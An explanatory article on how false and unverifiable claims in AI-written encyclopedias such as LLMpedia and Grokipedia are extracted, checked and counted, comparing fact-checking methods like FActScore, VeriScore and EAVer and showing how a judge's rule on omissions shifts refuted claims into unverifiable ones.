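# False and unverifiable claims in AI-written reference articles, and what self-grounding does about them

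## False claims and claims that cannot be checked

Large language models can now write whole encyclopedias. When researchers check the articles against independent evidence, such as the Wikipedia page on the same subject, they find some claims that the evidence contradicts and, usually, many more that it neither confirms nor contradicts. Self-grounding is a proposed remedy in which the model first lists its beliefs about the subject, with a confidence score for each, and then writes the article from that list.

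The main evidence on self-grounding comes from LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski, computer scientists in Dresden, generated with three language models. In *LLMpedia* (2026), they checked a random sample of the articles written by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Where Wikipedia had a page on the subject, that page contradicted 1.2% of the claims and neither confirmed nor contradicted 30.5%. These figures come from the current version of the paper, and the first version, from March 2026, has different numbers.

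### The three verdicts

Suppose a model writes that "the Ostrey Valley School dates from 1904" in an article on an obscure school, which we have invented for this example. This is an atomic claim because it states one fact and a person can check it without reading the rest of the article. Checking it requires evidence, meaning a fixed set of texts to compare the claim with. We can check this claim against three pages, using each in turn as the only evidence.

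The claim that a school was founded in 1904 is supported by a county history that gives that year. It would also be supported if the history mentioned only that the school celebrated its centenary in 2004, because a claim that follows directly from the text counts as supported. If the evidence is instead a newspaper archive that gives the year as 1911, the claim is refuted. If the evidence is a directory that lists the school's address and evening art classes but no founding date, the claim is unverifiable.

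In LLMpedia, a second language model, called the judge, checks each claim against the evidence and labels undecided claims "insufficient". The judge's instructions include the example of an article that dates a school to 1920. Evidence that dates the school to 1850 refutes the claim, while evidence that mentions only its location in Paris and its art programs leaves the claim undecided. To refute a claim, the evidence must contain a statement that cannot be true if the claim is true. Evidence that covers only part of a claim also leaves it undecided. The instructions have no rule for conflicting evidence, so when one source supports a claim and another contradicts it, the judge could justify either "supported" or "refuted".

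### Truth and checkability

Whether a claim is true and whether it can be checked are separate questions, though people often merge them. An AI-written article might say, for example, that a school opened in 1904. The date may be correct even though it appears in no text that a checker will see. Or the model may have produced 1904 because many schools of that sort date from about then, in which case the year is probably wrong, and the checker is no better able to tell.

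| | The evidence settles the claim | The evidence does not settle the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Supported: the school dates from 1904, and the county history gives that year | Unverifiable: the school dates from 1904, but the only page is the directory |
| **The claim is false** | Refuted: the school dates from 1911, and the newspaper gives that year | Unverifiable: the school dates from 1911, but the only page is the directory |

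The table is based on the assumption that the pages are right. If the county history has the wrong year, a claim that repeats it will be marked as supported even though it is false, and careful judging will not reveal the error.

When the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim, the claim gets the same verdict whether it is true or false, so the share of unverifiable claims is not an error rate. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) warn in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper on the project's website, that "insufficient" does not mean false. They also show how much the verdict can depend on the choice of evidence. The judge checked ten claims from GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research conference. It found four supported, none refuted and six unverifiable when it used Wikipedia as evidence. When it used a selection of reputable web pages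 instead, five of those six became supported. A claim is therefore unverifiable only relative to a particular set of texts, and many more texts exist about a well-documented conference than about a village school.

The school might also not exist. The companion paper warns that LLMpedia's method can produce articles on invented subjects. Almost no pages record that a particular school is imaginary, so a search for evidence would rarely contradict an article about one and would most likely find nothing. The article would then be left out of LLMpedia's accuracy figures, which cover only subjects with some usable evidence.

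### What an editor can do with each

The evidence that refutes a claim usually also contains the correction. If an article gives the year as 1904 and a newspaper page gives it as 1911, an editor who trusts the newspaper can change the year and cite the page. Someone has to notice the conflict first, but a program can find such conflicts by comparing texts across a very large number of articles.

An editor who cannot verify a claim has no correction to replace it with. Deleting the year loses a fact if 1904 is right, but keeping it may preserve a falsehood that looks exactly like the true sentences around it. The editor can also flag the sentence, which warns readers but leaves them to resolve the problem.

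Bill Adair, the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found both kinds of falsehood when he read about himself in Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) writes that one article gave him a long career in minor league baseball, which belonged to another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. A stranger could have caught that error by looking up either man. A second article credited him with an award from Manhattan College that he never won. Adair knew at once that this was false, but a stranger would have had a much harder time checking it, because web pages almost never list the awards a person has not won.

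### Wikipedia's verifiability policy

Wikipedia had to decide what to do with claims that cannot be checked long before language models could write them, because its volunteers also write from memory. Under its verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, an editor may not add a fact, even one they are sure of, unless a reliable source has already published it. Quotations need a citation, and so does any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The editor who adds or restores a statement must find the source, and other editors may remove the statement if it has no citation. They may therefore remove a true sentence about the Ostrey Valley School, and the former pupil who wrote it from memory cannot restore it without a reliable published source.

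Wikipedia's policy lets editors tag an unsourced claim "citation needed" as an interim step before removing it, since some editors object when others delete material without giving them time to find references. The policy requires editors to delete unsourced contentious statements about living people immediately. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted the stricter approach for all material. In a 2006 message that the policy cites, he wrote that half-remembered, unsourced information "should be removed, aggressively, unless it can be sourced".

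For years, Wikipedia's verifiability policy included the phrase "verifiability, not truth". Wikipedia's "Verifiable but not false" essay, which is editors' commentary and not policy, objects to reading this as indifference to truth. The rule is better understood as a substitute for trust, because readers can't judge whether an anonymous editor is honest or well informed, but they can open the cited source. With a language model, readers have even less to go on, because it can produce a plausible founding year for any school, including one that never existed.

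Wikipedia's standard of verifiability is broader than the LLMpedia judge's. Wikipedia requires only that a reliable published source exist somewhere, even if it is hard to access. Its policy counts documents in public archives as published, along with inscriptions in plain sight, such as a date carved over a school door. The LLMpedia judge uses only the texts that a program has fetched, so it marks some claims as unverifiable that a patient Wikipedia editor could source. Wikipedia is stricter in that it does not accept its own articles as sources, whereas the judge treats a Wikipedia page as evidence.

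### The distinction in language research

Fact-checking research has had a label for undecided claims since at least 2018, when FEVER appeared. FEVER is a large collection of claims, labeled supported, refuted or "not enough info", for testing fact-checking programs against Wikipedia. LLMpedia's three verdicts follow the same scheme.

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues drew a similar distinction between two ways an automatic summary can depart from its source document. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents the document, for example by giving 1904 where the document has 1911. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the document does not contain, such as a founding year when the document gives none, though the addition may be true. If an evidence page takes the place of the document, intrinsic hallucinations correspond roughly to refuted claims and extrinsic ones to unverifiable claims.

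That correspondence does not hold in more recent work, which uses the terms differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input, including additions that the input does not support.

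Neither definition depends on whether the claim is true. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo games of 2021. That answer was out of date by the end of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They do count a confident description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

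Outsiders cannot apply this test to the Ostrey Valley School, because they cannot search GPT-5-mini's training data to see whether any text gave 1904. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training data of most advanced models include Wikipedia, and by asking models about things that do not exist.

Saeed and Razniewski themselves use "hallucination" loosely. In one table of the later version, they abbreviate the refuted share as "Hall", and in the companion paper they say the unverifiable claims may be "plausible hallucination". The three verdicts avoid this problem because applying them requires only the claim and the evidence.

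### Encyclopedias from memory and from sources

LLMpedia draws only on a model's parametric memory, which is whatever the model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. It starts with an article on Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who ran the government's wartime research office. A program collects the links in that article and discards duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer". The model then writes an article on each remaining subject, and the cycle repeats. GPT-5-mini produced about a million articles this way, and two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, produced about 120,000 each. Saeed and Razniewski put the total at about 1.3 million, including some smaller runs on set topics.

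No sentence in these articles has a source in Wikipedia's sense. A school's founding year may have appeared somewhere in GPT-5-mini's training data, but the article does not record where. Writing without retrieved sources is useful for research because, as Saeed and Razniewski point out, when a model writes from retrieved pages, it is hard to separate what it had in memory from what it copied. They do not offer the articles as a reference work, and their companion paper advises people to consult authoritative sources on anything consequential.

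The alternative is to give the model outside documents to write from. STORM, a 2024 system by Shao and colleagues for writing Wikipedia-like articles, gathers material from the web before it writes. An editor who doubts a sentence can then, at least in principle, compare it with a document. The document may still be wrong, or the model may have misread it.

Grokipedia apparently uses outside sources too. Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes entries that a language model drafts and maintains. According to Adair, xAI's model Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles, which Wikipedia's license permits, and added material from elsewhere on the internet.

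xAI has not disclosed its method, so outsiders have to infer it from the articles. Saeed and Razniewski found one published article in which the model's exchanges with its tools were still visible, which is strong evidence of lookups. They also count it as a sign of retrieval that some articles blend several people into one. That is weaker evidence, because a model writing from memory can confuse namesakes as well.

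Readers of Grokipedia can suggest corrections, which an AI is supposed to review. The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reported in the summer of 2026 that none of the site's six million articles had changed since April 24. Until updates resumed in late September, a reader who found a page refuting a claim could not get the article changed.

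## How the claims in an article are extracted, checked and counted

LLMpedia's articles cite no sources, so anyone who wants to check one has to find the evidence separately. Saeed and Razniewski wrote a program that extracts claims from an article, looks up evidence about the subject, has the judge give each claim a verdict, and counts the verdicts. They ran it on a sample, because checking claims one by one is too expensive for a million articles. The audit on the project's website covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. The program took its evidence from Wikipedia for 1,277 of those subjects and from other web pages for the 733 that have no Wikipedia page.

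### Extracting the claims

The judge is GPT-4.1-nano, a very small OpenAI model. It reads the article and lists up to ten claims. Under its instructions, each claim must state a single fact, include the subject's name and be checkable against a reference encyclopedia. The judge must skip opinions and vague or hedged statements. Suppose an article reads: "The Ostrey Valley School, which dates from 1904, may have been the first in the valley to admit girls and is still much loved." The judge should extract only the founding date.

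Models sometimes extract claims that can't be understood on their own. In *Truth or Mirage?*, Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 extract claims from Wikipedia passages, with a prompt that required each claim to make sense by itself. One of the five claims it produced from two sentences about the Amazon rainforest was that "the region" includes territory belonging to nine nations. A checker who sees only that claim can't tell which region it means, and may find no evidence for it even though it is easy to confirm in context.

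### Finding the evidence

The program searches only for the subject's name. Saeed and Razniewski explain in their companion paper that this keeps an article's claims from influencing which evidence is found. If the program searched for "Ostrey Valley School founded 1904", the search engine would rank pages containing that year higher, including any that had copied the same mistake, and might never return a page that gives 1911.

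The preferred evidence is the full Wikipedia page on the subject, which the program fetches by title, following redirects. If Wikipedia has no page, the program searches the web and scores each result's quality from 0 to 100 according to its domain. It downloads full pages only from sites that score at least 60. Saeed and Razniewski set scores for 133 domains, among them Britannica at 100, Reuters at 94 and WebMD at 72. They excluded Wikipedia and its sister sites from the web search because using them would be circular. They also excluded social media, search engines and the AI answer engine Perplexity.

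A site outside the list of 133 can still provide evidence if its address ends in .edu, .gov or .org, because it gets a default score of 70. Other unlisted sites get 35. A local history society with a .org address could therefore provide evidence about the Ostrey Valley School, but the valley's newspaper, at a .com address, could not. The program tries at most three pages, starting with the highest-scoring one. If a site blocks the download, the program uses the short extract from the search results.

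The judge then receives the claims and the evidence together and returns a verdict and a short explanation for each claim. For a refuted claim, it also gives the type of error, such as a wrong date or person.

### Counting the verdicts

Suppose the judge has checked $N$ claims from an article and found $n_s$ supported, $n_r$ refuted and $n_u$ unverifiable. The three shares are

$$\text{supported share} = \frac{n_s}{N}, \qquad \text{refuted share} = \frac{n_r}{N}, \qquad \text{unverifiable share} = \frac{n_u}{N}.$$

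They always add up to 100%. Precision leaves the unverifiable claims out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r}.$$

Precision and the supported share can differ widely. When checked against Wikipedia, the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics had four supported claims, no refuted claims and six unverifiable ones. Its precision is 4/(4 + 0), or 100%, but its supported share is only 40%. Precision would still be 100% if all six unverifiable claims were false.

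If the original four claims stay supported and web pages support five of the six unverifiable ones, the supported share rises to 90%, the unverifiable share falls from 60% to 10%, and precision does not change.

Saeed and Razniewski calculate each figure for each article and then average across articles, so every article has equal weight. Pooling the claims instead would give nearly the same three shares, because nearly every audited article yields ten claims, but it could give a very different precision. If one article has ten supported claims and another has one supported, one refuted and eight unverifiable, pooling gives a precision of 11/12, or 92%. Averaging by article gives 75%, because the single refuted claim cuts the second article's precision to 50%.

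In the random sample from the later version of LLMpedia, the average supported share is 68.4% and the average refuted share is 1.2%. Putting those averages into the precision formula gives 98.3%, but the paper reports 97.1%, which is the average of the articles' individual precision scores. Precision is undefined for an article whose claims are all unverifiable, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

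Averages can also hide large differences between articles. Another test in the later version used LLMpedia articles on 1,000 of the subjects with the most-edited Wikipedia pages. The unverifiable share averaged 13.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.6 percentage points. Such a wide spread around such a low average means that most articles had few unverifiable claims and a minority had a great many. That minority is surprising because Wikipedia covers these subjects so heavily. Some of those articles may be full of obscure detail, or the program may have fetched an unsuitable page.

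### Earlier methods

LLMpedia's audit belongs to a line of methods that split a text into claims, retrieve evidence and check each claim. An influential early one is FActScore, from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They paid freelancers to split each biography into facts and check them against English Wikipedia. A relevant fact was either supported or not supported. The score for a biography $y$ with the set of facts $A_y$, checked against a source $C$, is

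$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the fact is supported and 0 if it is not. A system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

The formula gives every fact equal weight, however trivial. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet those assumptions. They also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge each fact. For each system, the best variant of this version came within 2 percentage points of the human score.

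The "factual precision" measure used by Min and colleagues corresponds to the supported share, because its denominator includes every fact. By their definition, the article on the computational linguistics meeting would have a precision of 40%. Comparing "precision" across papers therefore requires checking what each paper includes in the denominator.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against Google Search, so it can handle subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. It also rewrites claims with unclear references and tries to discard irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, which gives that statement four times the weight in the score.

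Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Advice, opinions and fiction do not count. "Verifiable" here means that evidence could settle the claim in principle, so the founding year of the Ostrey Valley School qualifies even if no surviving page mentions it. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with another method's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments.

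VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and judges it from the titles and short extracts of up to ten results. Song and colleagues began with three verdicts, but merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" because human annotators had found very few contradictions. Their final score also rewards longer answers. It combines the supported share $P$ with a recall term $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the median number of claims per response for that kind of task:

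$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If $K$ is 10, a response with only five claims, all supported, scores 67%.

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster replacement for VeriScore. It runs a search for each sentence of the response and combines the results. One specially trained model then extracts and judges all the claims in a single pass. The method keeps the two labels, and "unsupported" covers both details that the evidence contradicts and details missing from it.

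| Method | Claims checked | Search | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | All relevant facts | Wikipedia | Two |
| SAFE (2024) | All facts it considers relevant | Google, for each claim | Two |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable claims | Google, once per claim | Two |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | Verifiable claims | Google, once per sentence | Two |
| LLMpedia (2026) | Up to ten, none hedged | Subject's name only | Three |

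Some other recent methods also separate contradiction from missing evidence. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) has three labels, and a claim gets "not enough evidence" if some results support it and others contradict it. *OpenFC* (2026) has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. If a county history dates the Ostrey Valley School to 1904 and a newspaper dates it to 1911, an editor would find the fourth label more useful, because it shows there are sources to compare.

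### What two labels hide

Two articles might each make ten claims, seven of them supported by the evidence. In the first article, the evidence contradicts the other three claims. In the second, it doesn't mention them. A method that labels claims only as supported or unsupported gives both articles 70%. With three labels, 30% of the first article's claims are refuted and 30% of the second's are unverifiable.

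The "not supported" label can cover both claims that Wikipedia directly contradicts and claims that it doesn't. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts with this label from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before answering, and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For example, PerplexityAI gave November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia gave November 2020.

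Another seven were facts that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true. PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's credits, but neither her page nor the film's page connects the two. Min and colleagues call this a "page-level contradiction". LLMpedia's judge would have to mark it unverifiable. The remaining ten were five subjective statements, three annotation mistakes, one irrelevant statement and one case where Wikipedia was inconsistent. So fewer than half of the facts labeled "not supported" were direct contradictions. The sample is small and comes from one 2023 system, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

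### What changes the unverifiable share

Even with three labels, the unverifiable share depends on several choices in the audit, starting with how it searches for evidence. One of the annotators' mistakes in Min and colleagues' sample concerned Zamfir Arbore, who worked for the newspaper *Românul*. His Wikipedia page does not mention the job, but the newspaper's page does. LLMpedia's program reads only the subject's own Wikipedia page, so its judge would have to mark this true claim unverifiable. A search for the claim itself would be more likely to find the newspaper's page. Searching by the subject's name therefore tends to raise the unverifiable share, but it keeps the article's claims from determining which evidence is found. A search by name can also bring up a namesake's page, which might appear to refute a correct claim.

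Rajendhran and colleagues searched the web both for claims and for the sentences containing them. Only 17% of the web addresses from the claim searches also turned up in the sentence searches. Their scores still correlated fairly closely with VeriScore's, at 0.87 using claim searches and 0.80 using sentence searches, though the test sets were partly different. Verdicts may therefore depend less on the query than the list of pages does. But LLMpedia searches for the subject's name, which contains none of a claim's details, while a sentence contains most of them, so LLMpedia's choice of query could have a larger effect.

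The choice of sources also affects the results, though not always in the way the computational linguistics example suggests. For the 1,000 heavily edited subjects, 13.3% of claims were unverifiable when checked against Wikipedia and 23.0% when checked against the selected web pages. A few pages from reputable sites can cover less than one long Wikipedia article. For a subject with a short Wikipedia page, the web may be the better source. Lowering the quality threshold would let in the Ostrey Valley newspaper and settle more claims, but it would also let in sites that repeat errors.

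The verdict can also depend on how much of each page the judge reads. VeriScore's judge sees only search extracts. It found no support for a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because none of the extracts mentioned both the tigers and the era. Song and colleagues searched further themselves and found no evidence for or against the claim, so reading full pages would not always help.

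The limit of ten claims leaves most of an article unchecked. ChatGPT's biographies in Min and colleagues' study averaged about 35 facts in 155 words. At that density, an article of 716 words, LLMpedia's default target, would contain about 160 facts. Splitting the text into larger claims would give fewer, but ten would still be a small part of the total. The limit does prevent longer articles from having more errors counted simply because they are longer.

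The judge's instructions do not specify which ten claims to choose. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less often supported than those near the beginning, so if the judge takes most of its claims from an article's opening, the unverifiable share will probably be too low. Models can also take too many claims from the end. When Rajendhran and colleagues examined 21 responses by hand, they found that their model had missed claims in about 29% of them. In half of those cases, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

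Skipping hedged sentences probably lowers the unverifiable share, since writers tend to hedge what is hard to confirm. It also lets a model improve its figures by putting "reportedly" in front of every doubtful fact. FActScore and SAFE, by contrast, can count an opinion against the model even though no evidence could support it.

Leaving out subjects without evidence lowers the unverifiable share considerably. In the later version's random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 subjects have a Wikipedia page, and 30.5% of the claims about them are unverifiable. Another 311 have usable web evidence, with an unverifiable share of 41.8%, and the remaining 122 have neither. If every claim about those 122 counts as unverifiable, the share for the whole sample is about 42%. If Wikipedia is the only evidence and every claim about the 433 subjects without a page counts as unverifiable, the share for the same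 1,000 articles is about 61%.

### The cost of checking

Human checking is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and estimated that checking 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost $26,000.

Automatic checking also takes time and money. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore splits a typical response of 14 sentences into 23 claims. This requires 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model, or 60 calls in all. The process takes about 100 seconds, mostly on model calls, and the searches cost less than two cents.

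In 2024, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 responses with VeriScore on commercial models, or about $2.60 per response. At that price, checking LLMpedia's million GPT-5-mini articles would have cost about $2.6 million. Saeed and Razniewski spent about $3,500 in total on commercial models, including writing those articles. Song and colleagues also trained open models to do the same work without the fees.

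VeriFastScore cuts the time to about 23 seconds. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold overall speedup, though the average times they list imply about 4.5-fold. LLMpedia's audit saves money by looking up evidence once per subject, and the judge can check all ten claims in a single call.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the newest method here, needs about three searches per response, compared with about 16 for VeriFastScore, 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE in the same tests. EAVer sorts related claims into groups and reuses what it finds for each group. It also matched the reference labels better than the other search-based methods on both test sets, although it too has only two labels.

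Part of the saving comes from skipping the search when the model is confident about a whole group of claims. This is risky because models accept claims too readily when they rely on memory. On one test set, Claude Opus 4.8 without search accepted 69% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 42% for EAVer and 38% for VeriFastScore. The shortcut would be a particular problem for LLMpedia, because one model's memory would be used to check what another model wrote from memory.

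## How the checking rule moves claims between false and unverifiable

Suppose an AI-written article describes a fire that destroyed the Ostrey Valley School in 1931, and the page used as evidence never mentions a fire. A judge could mark the claim as refuted, taking the omission as a sign that the model made the fire up, or as unverifiable, since nothing on the page rules a fire out. The later version of LLMpedia requires the second verdict, because its instructions do not allow a judge to refute a claim based on missing information. This rule is probably the main reason the two versions of LLMpedia report such different numbers of false claims.

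### The rule and its enforcement

The instructions give the example of a claim about when a Paris school was founded. A page that gives a different date refutes the claim, but a page that gives no date leaves it undecided, however long and detailed the page is.

The difference between a conflict and an omission can depend on a few words. Suppose an article names Edith Marlow as head of the Ostrey Valley School in the 1920s. A county history refutes this if it states that the school had exactly three heads before 1940 and names three other people. If it only lists those three as "among the early heads", it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The judge, a very small model that checks up to ten claims at once, has to detect that difference.

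Saeed and Razniewski supplement the judge's instructions with a software step that changes some "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" after the judge has answered. This step changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. With 1.2% of claims refuted, that is about 0.03% of all claims.

On the project's website, LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation* lists 17,224 supported, 254 refuted and 15,390 unverifiable verdicts. The verdicts outnumber the claims because the program checks many claims against both Wikipedia and the web. If the software changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts there too, it changed about six. A rate this low means either that the judge almost always follows the rule or that the software catches only the obvious breaches.

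### The same titles in both versions

Both versions of LLMpedia report a test on 1,000 subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia pages. Saeed and Razniewski very probably checked the same articles twice, since the average length is 2,016 words and the judge is GPT-4.1-nano in both versions. Both versions also report results for a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, but the samples are different. The table gives the results with Wikipedia as evidence.

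| Articles | Version | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most-edited titles | First | 84.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 most-edited titles | Later | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Random sample | First | 74.7% | 9.8% | 15.5% |
| Random sample | Later | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

On the most-edited titles, the reported share of claims refuted by Wikipedia fell from one in 12 in the first version to one in 125 in the later version. Precision, calculated from the average shares, rose from 91% to 99%, although the supported share rose by only two percentage points. Grokipedia's scores on these titles come from the same two rounds of judging, so they need the same caution.

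The two shares also switched order. In the first version, refuted claims slightly outnumbered unverifiable ones on these titles, and the margin was wider in Llama's articles on Ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonization. On Dutch colonization, 18.3% of Llama's claims were refuted and 12.9% were unverifiable. So the finding that most unsupported claims are unverifiable rather than false depends partly on how the judge treats omissions.

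The silence rule cannot explain the whole change. It can make a refuted claim unverifiable but not supported, and the supported share also rose. The judge may have extracted different claims the second time, or accepted more claims as implied by the page.

The standard deviation of the unverifiable share across articles also rose, from 15.6 to 28.6 percentage points, so the additional unverifiable claims seem to cluster in a minority of articles. The program may have fetched a poor page for some subjects the second time. That could explain part of the rise in unverifiable claims, but it could hardly explain why refuted claims nearly disappeared from all the other articles.

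The first version includes the prompts for writing articles and selecting new subjects, but not the one for verifying claims, so readers can't compare the two versions' verification instructions. The effect of the silence rule is therefore inferred from the size and direction of the shift.

An experiment on other judges makes the inference more plausible. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four recent models on 150 claims with evidence pointing both ways, chosen from AVeriTeC, a 2023 collection of real claims from fact-checking organizations. The models could label a claim "conflicting", but they answered "supported" or "refuted" on 59% to 64% of the claims when the prompt only named the available labels, and on 21% to 48% when it gave detailed instructions and examples for "conflicting". Only the prompt differed, and it changed between 23 and 57 verdicts per model. The test concerned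 conflicting evidence, not missing evidence, but it shows that a judge's instructions can shift verdicts by as much as LLMpedia's numbers shifted.

The random samples are weaker evidence about the rule because other things changed besides the judging. The first version drew its sample from about 741,000 articles and the later version from about a million. Wikipedia had pages for 613 of the 1,000 subjects in the first sample and 567 in the second. The unverifiable share rose by 15 percentage points, while the refuted share fell by 8.6. Even if every claim that left the refuted category became unverifiable, more than six points of the rise would need another explanation, such as more obscure subjects.

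The pattern is similar for subjects without a Wikipedia page, where the program checks claims against selected web pages. The unverifiable share rose from 24.9% to 41.8%, and the refuted share fell from 11.9% to about 0.6%. The first version's self-grounding experiment also used the earlier judging, so its refuted shares are not comparable with the later version's.

### How often a person agreed with the judge

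Saeed and Razniewski had one annotator check the judge's verdicts on two sets of claims, one of 99 and one of 30. In both sets, the annotator agreed with the judge least often on refuted claims, at 81.8% in the larger set and 70.0% in the smaller. These percentages are consistent with each set containing equal numbers of each verdict, which would mean agreement on 27 of 33 refuted claims and 7 of 10, respectively.

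If those were the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 91% for the larger set and about 40% to 89% for the smaller. The larger set is enough to show that most of the judge's refutations are correct, but not whether a tenth or a third of them are wrong.

Errors of that kind would barely change the share of claims marked refuted. If a fifth of the refuted verdicts were mistaken, the share in the random sample would fall from 1.2% to about 1.0%. Contradictions that the judge missed could change it far more, because many more claims were marked unverifiable than refuted. If the evidence contradicted 4% of the claims marked unverifiable, the refuted share would double.

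The human validation is too small to exclude this. Even if the annotator had agreed with the judge on all 33 unverifiable claims, the true error rate for that verdict could still be as high as 9%. That could raise the refuted share by up to 2.7 percentage points. The validation therefore supports the refuted verdicts the judge gave, but leaves considerable doubt about how many claims the judge should have refuted.

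With a single annotator, we also can't know which of the two was right when they disagreed. People often differ on such verdicts. Xu notes that AVeriTeC's annotators reached an agreement score of 0.619, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### When an omission counts against a claim

The silence rule treats all omissions alike, but some are much more informative than others. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had language models write 92 false news stories and then tested whether models could detect the errors. In one story, a volcano erupted near Worcester, Massachusetts, in May 2024. A real eruption there would have been in the news for weeks, so an empty search result is close to proof that it never happened. In another, a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, was to take place at Arsenal Park. A small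 local event may leave few traces online, so an empty search result is only weak evidence that the claim is false.

Probability theory makes the difference precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before anyone looks at the page, and let $m$ be the probability that the page would mention the fact if it were true. Suppose also that the page would never mention the event if it had not happened. If the page does not mention it, the probability that the claim is true becomes

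$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose that 80% of the model's claims like the one about the fire at the Ostrey Valley School are true, so $p = 0.8$. A directory entry with an address and a list of evening classes would rarely mention a fire, so let $m$ be 0.05. If the entry doesn't mention one, an editor should still think the fire is 79% likely to have happened. A full history of the school would probably describe a fire that destroyed it, so let $m$ be 0.9. If the history doesn't mention one, the probability falls to 29%.

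Under the silence rule, the judge gives both claims the same verdict, although an editor has more reason to suspect the one that the history omits than the one that the directory omits. The refuted share will therefore tend to understate how many claims are false, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

There is still good reason not to call the fire refuted, because a judge that refuted every claim with a 29% chance of being true would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. An editor who deletes a refuted claim can usually point to the sentence that contradicts it, but for the fire the editor could offer only an estimate of what a historian would have written.

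Two of the facts that Min and colleagues examined show the same contrast. The lack of a film credit for Julia Faye was reasonable evidence against the claim, but Zamfir Arbore's page omitted a job he really had.

Human fact-checkers are less strict than LLMpedia's judge about when to call a claim false. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, who created the AVeriTeC collection of claims, observed that fact-checkers often call a claim refuted when they have found nothing to support it. The labels in AVeriTeC's development set fit that observation, with 305 of the 500 claims labelled refuted and only 35 labelled "not enough evidence". Part of the imbalance may be because fact-checkers tend to choose claims they expect to settle.

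Their practice suits them better than it would suit LLMpedia. A fact-checker who has searched many places for a particular claim has good reason to expect some trace of it if it is true. LLMpedia's judge often has only one general page, for which $m$ is usually lower than for a thorough search, so an omission is weaker evidence against the claim.

### Whether a judge can weigh an omission

A more refined rule would let the judge refute a claim when a full page omits something it would surely have mentioned. The judge would then have to estimate $m$, and a wrong estimate could lead it to refute a claim that is probably true. If the school's historian left out half of all events of this kind, $m$ is 0.5 and the fire is 67% likely to have happened. A judge that assumed 0.9 would put the figure at 29% and might refute the claim.

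Recent tests give little reason to trust judges with that estimate. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked whether a cited document was still in force. They could consult the documents' texts and a publisher's record of which documents had replaced others. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations for those documents than they did from the texts alone, so the gap in the record had led them to discount evidence in the texts.

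The judges made this mistake even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement. When the researchers marked the record as incomplete or unverified, three of the four judges performed largely as they had with the texts alone, including raising false alarms. A judge may therefore need to be told how complete a source is, and Wikipedia pages don't have a label for this.

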